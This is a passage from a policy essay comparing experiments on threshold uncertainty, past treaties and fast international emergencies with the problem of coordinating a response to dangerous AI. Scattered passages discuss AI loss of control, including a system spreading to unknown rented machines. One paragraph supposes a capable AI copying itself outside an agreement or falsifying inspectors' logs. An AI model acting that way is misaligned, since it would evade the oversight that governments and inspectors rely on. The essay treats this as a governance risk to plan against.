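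When the threshold was unknown, no player's contribution was clearly decisive. Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to each player, and the ordinary return on a chip added €0.05. An expensive chip therefore cost its buyer €1 and returned only €0.20, although it was worth €2 to the group of ten. This put the players back in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would have ended with €30 if everyone had bought all their chips and €16 if no one had bought any. Many compromised by buying only their ten cheap chips, but if all ten players did this, the total would be exactly 100, when catastrophe was still certain.

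Players who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more chips on average than those who knew it, but roughly four in five then bought fewer than they had pledged. Among players who knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged. Barrett later publicised each player's record in a game modelled on the Paris climate agreement. Inside Climate News reports that this "name-and-shame" version barely increased contributions.

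Cooperation also failed when the uncertainty was quite small. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg progressively narrowed the range of possible thresholds. No group avoided catastrophe when the range was 135 to 165 or 140 to 160, but four in ten did when it was 145 to 155. Hurlstone and colleagues gave some groups better information halfway through the game. At the average threshold, 30% of groups given no new information would have succeeded, compared with 40% of those given a vague warning and 70% of those given a precise one. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance.

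Players do even worse when they don't know the probability of each possible threshold. In Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues' *Coordination Under Threshold Uncertainty in a Public Goods Game*, contributions were particularly low and erratic in that condition, although groups did better when some members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

AI involves both known and unknown thresholds. If the only copies of a dangerous system run in four data centres, each in a different country, all four governments know that the response will fail without any one of them. If the system may have spread to an unknown number of rented machines, each government can doubt whether closing its own sites would make any difference. A reliable list of where a model is running would tell officials which sites to close and could also improve cooperation. A slowdown in AI development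 is harder to coordinate because nobody can say at what level of capability a system would become impossible to contain, and developers have a reason to assume that the danger begins just beyond their next model.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's second version, the loss was never below €10, so averting it was always worth the €6 that a fair share cost. The players didn't have to decide whether the catastrophe was real, whereas some AI experts think that loss of control won't happen at all. The experiment therefore doesn't show that doubts about how bad a disaster might be are harmless.

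### From student groups to states

Experiments like these are good at identifying causes. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups had the same money, the same opportunity to talk and the same range of people, so the uncertain threshold almost certainly caused the collapse in cooperation. The results also show that people who know they share an interest in avoiding a disaster do not automatically act on it.

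The success rates do not transfer to governments, and they are imprecise even for students. Five successes in ten groups is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The two versions with an unknown threshold had no successes in twenty groups combined, which is much stronger evidence because it makes a true rate above about 17% unlikely. The students were also gambling with only €20, and people may be much more careful when a country is at stake.

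States differ from these groups in ways that could make them cooperate less. The players mostly had equal resources, while D's government might have to close its hospitals and A's might close only an office block. Each player also decided alone, whereas a minister has to satisfy colleagues and voters, who may prefer a hard bargainer. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) found that groups electing representatives to play for them tended to choose selfish players.

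Other differences favour states. They are not anonymous, they will meet again, and they have diplomats and scientific advisers whose job is to find out what other governments intend. They can also change the rules of the game before they play, which the students could not. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend restricting trade with countries that stay out of an agreement, as the ozone treaty did. If a country would lose more from the restrictions than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects the others to. For AI, governments that control advanced chips could sell them only to operators that had installed a working off switch and let outsiders test it.

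## The record of slow agreements on shared dangers

Restricting trade with countries that stay out of a treaty, as Barrett and Dannenberg recommend, has helped one agreement succeed. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments soon turned this into a ban, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and a fund helped developing countries pay for the change.

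Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, the parties have phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals and had paid nearly $5.1 billion into the protocol's fund by May 2023. If they keep complying, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, and NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes its size to unusual weather. The hole would have been roughly 10–20% larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

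Governments report their own production, but anyone with the right instruments can check the total by sampling the air. Official reports indicated that CFC production had stopped by the start of 2010, so the amount of CFC-11 in the air should then have fallen faster. By 2013 it was falling more slowly, and NOAA (2021) traced about half of the extra emissions to eastern Asia. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* concludes that factories in eastern China had probably made the gas after the ban. Scientists announced the problem in 2018. China's government reported arrests, seizures and demolished plants, according to the German science news service idw, though Chinese inspectors found far less of the gas than the air measurements implied. Emissions dropped sharply between 2018 and 2019.

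This case is encouraging because outsiders caught a violation without entering the country. But the scientists needed about five years to detect it, and the World Meteorological Organization warns that the monitoring network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The treaty also largely exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that rising emissions of these chemicals, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

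The ban on CFCs was also unusually cheap. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cites US government estimates that the ban would cost the United States $21 billion and bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had acted, so it had no incentive to free ride. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the replacements.

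Smallpox eradication was cheap too, but it needed far more participants. When the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967, the disease infected at least 10 million people a year and killed about two million. Every infected country had to take part, because the virus could return from any of them. Despite the Cold War, the Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money and staff. Teams increasingly searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case instead of trying to vaccinate everyone.

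Health workers could recognise smallpox by its rash, and the eradication campaign paid rewards to people who reported a case. Once a formerly infected country had gone two years without a case, an international commission visited to check that it was free of the disease. The last natural infection was in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the infected countries paid roughly two-thirds of it.

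### Nuclear and biological weapons

Governments have found it much harder to give up weapons. In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. The authority would inspect all countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. The United States would destroy its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping the veto.

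A UN commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Historians still dispute whether either government really wanted a deal. Even if both had, each side's plan required the other to take a large risk first. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. Under the Soviet timetable, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check for secret programmes elsewhere. Two governments that each run a dangerous AI system could reach a similar deadlock over which of them switches its system off first.

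The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, required less. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Other members promised not to acquire any, and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear sites to check that no uranium or plutonium has gone missing. About 190 states have joined the treaty.

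In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. As of 2026, nine do: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves only part of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build them. The treaty's inspections also had a serious gap. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider rights to look for undeclared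 sites, but each country must agree to them.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 looked like an easier agreement to reach. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because officials doubted that biological weapons had much military use. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling them and has nearly 190 members, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself.

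The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that it took defectors to expose the programme. The first important one, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

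Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were also violating the Biological Weapons Convention. They weren't, but he had no way to find out under the treaty. Alibek said the programme had made smallpox by the ton, so the country that gave the most vaccine to the eradication campaign was preparing to spread the same disease. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could raise the same objection to inspections of their code.

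### Climate change

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–2012. It set no limits for China or India. Sunstein cites an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada missed its target and withdrew in 2011 without penalty. Most of the countries that stayed in met their targets, some by buying credits from others, but global emissions kept rising.

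The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced assigned targets with pledges that each country chooses for itself. Nearly every country joined. Members report on their progress but face no penalty for missing their pledges. The United States left in January 2026, for the second time.

Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, Dawn reports. UNEP now projects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep all their pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

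The Paris Agreement aimed to hold warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Average temperatures from January to September 2026 were about 1.47°C above the pre-industrial level, according to WMO's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026). The full year is virtually certain to exceed 1.5°C, as 2024 did, and the 2023–2026 average is expected to exceed it too, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). The goal refers to an average over decades, so these years do not formally breach it, but UNEP now considers a breach unavoidable. In UNEP's best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C, which requires emissions to fall by 45% by 2035, while current pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

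Governments have therefore missed their goal but avoided a considerably worse path. It is hard to tell how much of that improvement came from the Paris Agreement and how much from the falling prices of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which made cutting emissions cheaper for everyone. Subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere helped bring those prices down, and some began long before the agreement.

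### The Y2K repair

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could have mistaken 2000 for 1900, a fault known as Y2K. Companies and governments repaired their own systems without a treaty, at a worldwide cost that the consultancy Gartner estimated at $300–600 billion. A small international centre, with World Bank funding, helped officials from well over 100 countries share methods and warnings. Regulators, auditors and customers pressed organisations to prove that their systems were ready. Russian and American officers spent New Year's Eve watching missile-warning data together at an American base in Colorado, so that a computer error would not look like an attack.

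Few serious failures followed. In one of the worst, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The small number of failures at the start of 2000 is poor evidence that the Y2K repairs were unnecessary, because programmers had found and fixed many real faults. Some critics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, since Italy and Russia had done much less than the United States and also had few problems. But countries that started late could use tools and corrected software that others had already paid for, and many depended less on old computers. The critics may still be right that some of the money was wasted.

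### What separates the successes from the failures

The cases differ on five features that plausibly affect whether governments can agree and keep their word.

| Case | Actors who mattered | Cost of restraint or effort | Substitutes | Verification | Clarity of the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | A few dozen countries, fewer companies | Low | Good within a few years | Easy, from the air | Fairly high | Success |
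| Smallpox | Every infected country | Low | Not needed | Easy, with field visits | Very high | Success |
| Baruch Plan | Two | Very high | None | Possible, but intrusive | High | Failure |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A few dozen capable states | High for some | Allies' protection, civilian reactors | Good at declared sites | High | Partial success |
| Biological weapons | A few dozen capable states | Apparently low | Other weapons | Very hard | High | Failure to stop the Soviet Union |
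| Climate | About 20 large emitters | High, but falling | Poor at first, now good for electricity | Fairly easy | High, with unclear thresholds | Partial success |
| Y2K | Millions of organisations | Moderate | Corrected software | Owners could test their own systems | High, with an exact date | Success |

Cost seems to matter more than the number of actors. The Baruch Plan needed only two governments to agree and failed, while millions of organisations fixed the Y2K bug in their computers. Ozone loss and climate change both involve invisible gases that mix across borders, and scientists can measure both, but replacing CFCs was far cheaper than replacing coal, oil and gas. Low cost isn't always enough. Complying with the Biological Weapons Convention cost little, but Soviet leaders cheated because they saw an advantage in it and expected to get away with it.

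These comparisons can't show how much each feature matters. Even if each of the five features could only be high or low, there would be 32 combinations, and the table has only seven cases. The features also affect one another. Chemical companies worked harder on substitutes for CFCs once they expected a ban, and those substitutes then made a stricter ban affordable. A government that delays regulation until restraint is cheap may therefore wait a long time.

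### Where advanced AI fits

An agreement on advanced AI may have to cover only a handful of companies when a dangerous ability first appears, but thousands of organisations a few years later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that only a few companies can make high-end chips, in fewer than 20 plants, which could make an agreement easier. But software is much easier to copy than a uranium plant. Once somebody steals or publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it, and the amount needed tends to fall.

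A long halt to AI development would be closer to the Baruch Plan than to the ozone treaty, because companies and governments would have to give up more. DuPont could stop making CFCs and remain a huge chemical company, whereas advanced AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and governments expect military and economic advantages from it. Preparing for an emergency requires them to give up far less. Off switches, incident reports and joint exercises cost money, as the Y2K repairs did, but no country has to give up its best systems until something goes wrong.

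Substitutes exist for many uses of AI. If D's hospitals could fall back on an older model or another company's system, D's government would find it easier to keep the suspect copy switched off. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests that an agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications of AI, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology. Neither arrangement would satisfy a government that wants the most powerful system because its rivals don't have it.

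Large data centres are visible, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that monitoring them would not be enough to verify an agreement between rival states, which could build secret data centres or spread a model's training over several sites. It favours tracking chips from the factory onwards. This resembles the IAEA's accounting for uranium, except that a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work in seconds.

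Biological weapons are the closest parallel to AI, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to rely on norms, transparency and contact between experts where formal verification is too hard. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged information voluntarily since 1987, but the Soviet Union's declarations left out its weapons programme. Such measures can reassure honest governments about one another, but they are unlikely to expose a government determined to cheat.

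The danger from AI is also less clear than the danger in most of these cases. Smallpox left a rash that a villager could recognise from a picture, while experts still disagree about how likely loss of control over AI is and where the danger begins. However, governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They could act on incomplete evidence because acting was inexpensive. The same reasoning supports emergency preparations for AI, but it gives less support to a worldwide halt.

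### Choosing the comparison cases

The conclusion can depend on which cases are included. Of the seven in the table, three (43%) are clear successes and five (71%) are at least partial successes. A sceptic could reasonably drop smallpox and Y2K, since neither required anyone to give up a valuable technology, which would leave one clear success in five (20%). An optimist could add the treaties that ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere and banned chemical weapons. None of these percentages is a probability that governments would cooperate on AI.

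Researchers can choose from many precedents for AI institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists studies that use the world's civil aviation body, the CERN physics laboratory, financial standard-setters and several arms control treaties as models. Researchers who start from aviation will tend to find that governments cooperate well on safety, because airlines and their home countries both lose when aircraft crash, while those who start from arms control will find rivals looking for an advantage. Writers should explain why their case resembles AI in the ways that matter to their argument, and what a less convenient case would suggest.

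Successful prevention also distorts the sample, because it leaves people little to remember. Many people remember Y2K as a false alarm, and few people under 50 have ever seen smallpox. A list of famous dangers therefore probably contains too many failures. A list of famous treaties contains too many successes, because it omits dangers on which governments never opened negotiations. Both lists also omit any failure that killed everyone, since only survivors could compile them.

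None of these dangers was a technology that acts on its own, which further limits the comparison with AI. The smallpox virus spread and evolved without human help, but neither it nor CFC-11 could plan ways around the controls. A capable AI system might do so by copying itself to a country outside the agreement or falsifying the logs that inspectors rely on. Past treaties are therefore better evidence of whether governments would agree than of whether their agreement would contain the system.

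The ozone treaty's parties also had time to correct their mistakes. They began with a 50% cut that was too weak, strengthened it several times, and took years to notice and stop illegal CFC-11 production. Even so, the ozone layer is likely to recover. If a dangerous AI system were already spreading, governments might have only days to correct their mistakes.

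## The record of fast international emergencies

Governments have also faced shared dangers that gave them only hours, days or months to respond. Their responses have varied widely. In October 2008 they arranged a rescue of the world's banks in three days, but in 1986 the Soviet Union waited almost three days to tell other countries that a reactor was burning at Chernobyl.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday, 26 April 1986. Soviet officials knew within hours but warned no foreign government, and on Monday Sweden found out for itself. At about 10 a.m., staff at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm, reported that workers passing through the exit gate had set off alarms. The workers had picked up radioactive material outdoors, and the plant was not leaking.

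The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes Sweden's response to the first alarm. A national task force met at 10:30 under an existing plan. Sweden's defence research institute had built a network of air samplers to check that countries were obeying bans on nuclear tests. The mixture of radioactive substances in a Stockholm filter showed that there had been a reactor accident, and wind data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the institute had named five candidate sites, including Chernobyl. Sweden produced this list three hours after the first alarm, without any help from the Soviet Union. It could have been faster, since radiation had begun to rise at some Swedish measuring stations the day before.

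The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the 1986 Chernobyl explosion until nearly 68 hours after it happened. Soviet officials had told Scandinavian governments for six hours that nothing had happened, according to Time, before a Moscow newsreader announced in four sentences at 9 p.m. that an accident had damaged a reactor. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA, said the agency had heard nothing until late on the day of the announcement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reactor Fire Out, Atom Agency Says* (1986). UPI (1986) reported that the White House had apparently received no diplomatic notice, although Moscow and Washington had shared a hotline since 1963.

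The Soviet leadership discussed what to disclose that same Monday. In the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), Mikhail Gorbachev calls for a quick statement, and Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, says the Americans will notice the radioactive cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko wants wording that will not cause panic. Nobody mentions Sweden's questions, so it is unclear how much they sped up the announcement. When Gorbachev asks, "Don't we have planned measures?", nobody describes any. Vorotnikov (1986) recorded in *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* that the Politburo heard the next morning that the situation at the plant was catastrophic.

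Only the Soviet Union could contain the Chernobyl accident. Its helicopters dropped sand, clay and lead on the reactor, and workers later encased it in concrete. Other governments could only protect their own people, which Sweden did partly by keeping dairy cows off contaminated grass. Countries' safety limits differed widely. Sweden accepted up to 2,000 becquerels of radioactive iodine in a litre of milk, while West Germany's federal government recommended 500 and the state of Hesse allowed only 20. The Swedish institute generously judged that different countries' limits agreed reasonably well, given how hastily officials had set them.

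Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. They could move quickly partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985. If an accident may send a significant amount of radiation across a border, the convention obliges the state responsible to notify the IAEA and any country that may be affected "forthwith". Each party must also keep a contact point available at all times. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists 136 parties to the convention, including four international organisations.

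The convention's record is mixed. Japan was in touch with the IAEA on the day of the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima plant in 2011. But in autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that no country had reported. Researchers searched for the source using more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. They traced it to Russia, whose officials denied responsibility, as Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* reports. The convention makes reports of less serious accidents voluntary, and the state that had the accident is the first to judge how serious it is. Because the levels over Europe were harmless, Russia could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone even if the ruthenium was its own.

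### COVID-19

By the time COVID-19 appeared, the written rules for reporting disease outbreaks were stricter. WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005) took effect in 2007 and bind nearly every country. Article 6, as reproduced by the Council of the EU, requires a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. Because the 24 hours start only after the assessment, a government can delay notification by assessing slowly. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026) explains that, under Article 43, travel and trade restrictions must go no further than reasonable alternatives that protect health equally well. A government that significantly interferes with international traffic must tell the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons, but neither article sets a penalty for noncompliance.

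On 31 December 2019, WHO staff in China found a public notice from Wuhan's health authority about a cluster of pneumonia cases. The WHO asked China for information the next day, activated its emergency team, and repeated the request on 2 January. China replied on 3 January. That day, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for spreading "false rumours" about a new virus, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*. In a closed conference call on 14 January, Chinese health officials warned colleagues of a major public health event. The same day, the WHO said publicly that there was no clear evidence that the virus passed between people. China's leaders gave their first public instructions on 20 January.

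The scientific part of verification went much better. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome by 11 January, so laboratories everywhere could design tests and vaccines without waiting for a sample.

On 22 and 23 January 2020, the WHO's emergency committee could not agree on whether to recommend declaring COVID-19 an international emergency. It reached consensus on 30 January, and the director-general declared the emergency that day, the sixth under the International Health Regulations, according to the WHO. This was thirty days after the WHO first learned of the cluster, when there were only 98 known cases and no deaths outside China. But the declaration didn't oblige any government to prepare, and many did little for weeks. An independent panel set up by the WHO later called February 2020 a lost month, which is why COVID-19 often comes up in arguments about how governments would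 react to a warning about AI.

When governments did act, they mostly acted alone. The WHO had advised against restricting travel, but by late April 2020 every destination had travel restrictions. New Zealand and Taiwan kept deaths very low that year by combining strict border controls with measures at home. Export bans are harder to defend. In early March, Germany and France restricted exports of masks and other protective equipment while Italy was appealing to its European partners for help. By late April, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with export bans or limits on medical goods. Each government was protecting its own hospitals, but countries that made no masks could not respond with mask export bans of their own.

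COVID-19 vaccines arrived faster than almost anyone had expected. Britain authorised the first widely tested one, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genome was published. The previous record for a new vaccine, against mumps, was about four years. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year of use. Several companies succeeded at around the same time, with billions of dollars from governments that ordered doses before knowing whether they would work.

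Those advance orders also gave rich countries earlier access to vaccines. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme, had aimed to deliver two billion doses by then but delivered fewer than half. One reason was that India, home to its main supplier, halted most exports in spring 2021 to deal with its own severe outbreak.

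In November 2021, South Africa promptly told the WHO about a new variant, omicron, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The bans did little to stop a variant that was already spreading elsewhere, and they further weakened the reporting system by showing governments that an honest warning can hurt the country that gives it.

The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but it has not taken effect. They left the hardest question, how to share dangerous viruses and the products companies make from them, to an annex. The agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt that annex, and 60 countries must then ratify it. Members missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. Talks in July ended without a breakthrough, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026), and those in September achieved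 little.

NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that wealthy countries want scientists everywhere to have immediate access to data on new viruses, while poorer countries want a guarantee that they will get the resulting vaccines if they share their data. Wealthy countries have agreed that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to the WHO, but they don't want researchers to have to sign contracts before using the data. One compromise would leave the data open and attach conditions to selling any resulting product. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, a nonprofit, objects that poorer countries would then have given away their bargaining power, since a company could refuse to sign a contract years later.

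Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits after two weeks of talks in November, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that members now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. The United States has left the WHO and is outside the talks. It is making its own deals with individual countries, and some of these deals trade virus data for health aid.

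### The dollar swap lines of 2008

In the financial crisis of 2008, the world's banks ran short of dollars. European banks had bought American mortgage securities and other dollar assets with short-term dollar loans that they kept renewing. When lenders stopped trusting banks, the banks could no longer get these loans. The European Central Bank (ECB) could create as many euros as it liked, but only the US Federal Reserve could create dollars.

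A swap line gets dollars from one central bank to another. Suppose a euro is worth $1.40. The ECB gives the Federal Reserve €1 billion and receives $1.4 billion, which it lends to European banks against collateral. On an agreed date, perhaps three months later, the ECB returns the $1.4 billion with interest and gets its €1 billion back, even if the exchange rate has changed. If a European bank fails to repay, the ECB takes the loss, so the Federal Reserve doesn't have to judge the health of hundreds of foreign banks.

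The Federal Reserve opened dollar swap lines to the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank in December 2007, four months after the first serious trouble in the markets. Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on Monday, 15 September 2008. By Thursday the Federal Reserve had raised the limit on its swap lines from $67 billion to $247 billion and added the central banks of Japan, Britain and Canada. In mid-October it removed the limit for four of these central banks, and by the end of the month 14 central banks had swap lines. Lending peaked in December at more than $580 billion, and the central banks repaid all of it.

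These decisions needed no treaty. Central bankers watched the same interest rates every day, already met regularly, and had legal authority to lend. The Federal Reserve also had selfish reasons to help, because foreign banks short of dollars were pushing up American interest rates and might have had to dump American assets. Six of the central banks made their swap lines permanent in 2013. When COVID-19 caused another rush for dollars in March 2020, the Federal Reserve made those lines cheaper and reopened lines to nine other central banks within days.

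Cooperation was much worse elsewhere in the same crisis. The British bank Barclays was negotiating to buy Lehman the weekend before it failed, but British regulators would not waive a rule requiring a shareholder vote. Two weeks later, Ireland guaranteed its largest banks' debts and deposits without consulting its neighbours, and savers began moving money out of British banks. The swap lines excluded most of the world. The Federal Reserve refused one to Iceland, whose three largest banks collapsed in October. Those banks had made so many bad loans that dollars alone might not have saved them. The lines relieved the dollar shortage but could not prevent a deep recession.

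### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile first reported asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and scientists that operates under a UN recommendation, issues a formal notice if an object more than about 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. It had already set out that threshold in a 2017 report.

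Three centres, two in Europe and one in the United States, independently calculated the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032. Once they agreed that it had passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sent its notice on 29 January 2025. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a 1.3% chance of impact, a size of 40–90 metres, and a possible blast zone reaching 50 kilometres from the impact point. The area at risk ran from the eastern Pacific to South Asia. The UN's space office passed the warning to all member states.

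A separate group of space agencies plans missions to deflect asteroids, and its own threshold is a 1% chance of impact and a diameter above 50 metres. It met the following week and decided that it was too early to act, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). The warning network decided in advance that it would issue its next notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, as a signal for planning on the ground, or fell below 1%, as an all-clear (IAWN, 2025).

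The impact probability reached 3.1% on 18 February, fell below 1% by the 21st, and was 0.004% when IAWN issued its all-clear on the 24th, according to its *Final Notification* (2025). Such a rise and fall is normal. Each observation narrowed the band of places where the asteroid might be in December 2032. While the Earth lay inside the band, it filled a growing share of it, so the probability rose. The probability fell when further narrowing left the Earth outside the band. Later observations put the asteroid's size at about 60 metres and, in March 2026, ruled out a collision with the Moon, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

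The asteroid warning worked very well, but it tested only the easy steps. Nobody had to choose between deflecting the asteroid and evacuating a city, and governments would have had nearly eight years to do either. A deflection that partly failed could have moved the impact from one country to another. The space agencies' legal group was still working out who must act, which methods are lawful and who pays for damage. Funding for the group's coordinator had run out the previous August.

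### What distinguished the better responses

Four features seem to have helped, though no case had all of them in full.

| | Chernobyl | COVID-19 | Swap lines | 2024 YR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold agreed beforehand | None between states | A duty to report, but no fixed number | None | Yes, 1% and 10 metres |
| International body already staffed | Yes, but not told | Yes | Central banks in regular contact | Yes |
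| One actor able to supply the remedy | Soviet Union, at the reactor | A few vaccine makers | Federal Reserve | A few space agencies, untested at this size |
| Reason to hide the event | Strong | Strong in Wuhan | Strong for banks, weak for central banks | Almost none |
| Time taken | 68 hours from explosion to announcement | 30 days from WHO's first knowledge to emergency | 3 days from Lehman's failure to larger lines | 33 days from first report to notice |

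A preset threshold saves time because nobody has to argue about whether a danger is serious enough to report. It also makes a false alarm less embarrassing, because whoever raised it was following a rule, as the asteroid network was. But the central banks enlarged their swap lines within days without a threshold, and China's officials withheld what they knew despite a duty to report. A threshold probably helps most when outsiders can check whether events have crossed it. Anyone with the observations could calculate the asteroid's path, but the WHO could not count patients in Wuhan's hospitals.

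Staffed bodies helped the Swedish task force and the central banks act faster. The WHO had its emergency team at work within a day but then had to wait for China's answers, because staff with no right to enter a country or read its records depend on that country's cooperation.

When one actor can respond alone, a dozen governments don't have to agree, but everyone else depends on that actor. The Federal Reserve chose which countries to help, and rich governments bought the first vaccines for themselves. Only the Soviet government could put out the fire at Chernobyl, and it had kept the fire secret.

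Having no reason to hide an emergency may matter most at the start. Nobody had caused the asteroid, and no country could lose face by reporting it. But people sometimes share information even when there are strong motives to hide it. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome while officials were still playing down the outbreak, and South Africa reported omicron although it could have guessed that travel restrictions would follow.

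### How a fast AI incident would compare

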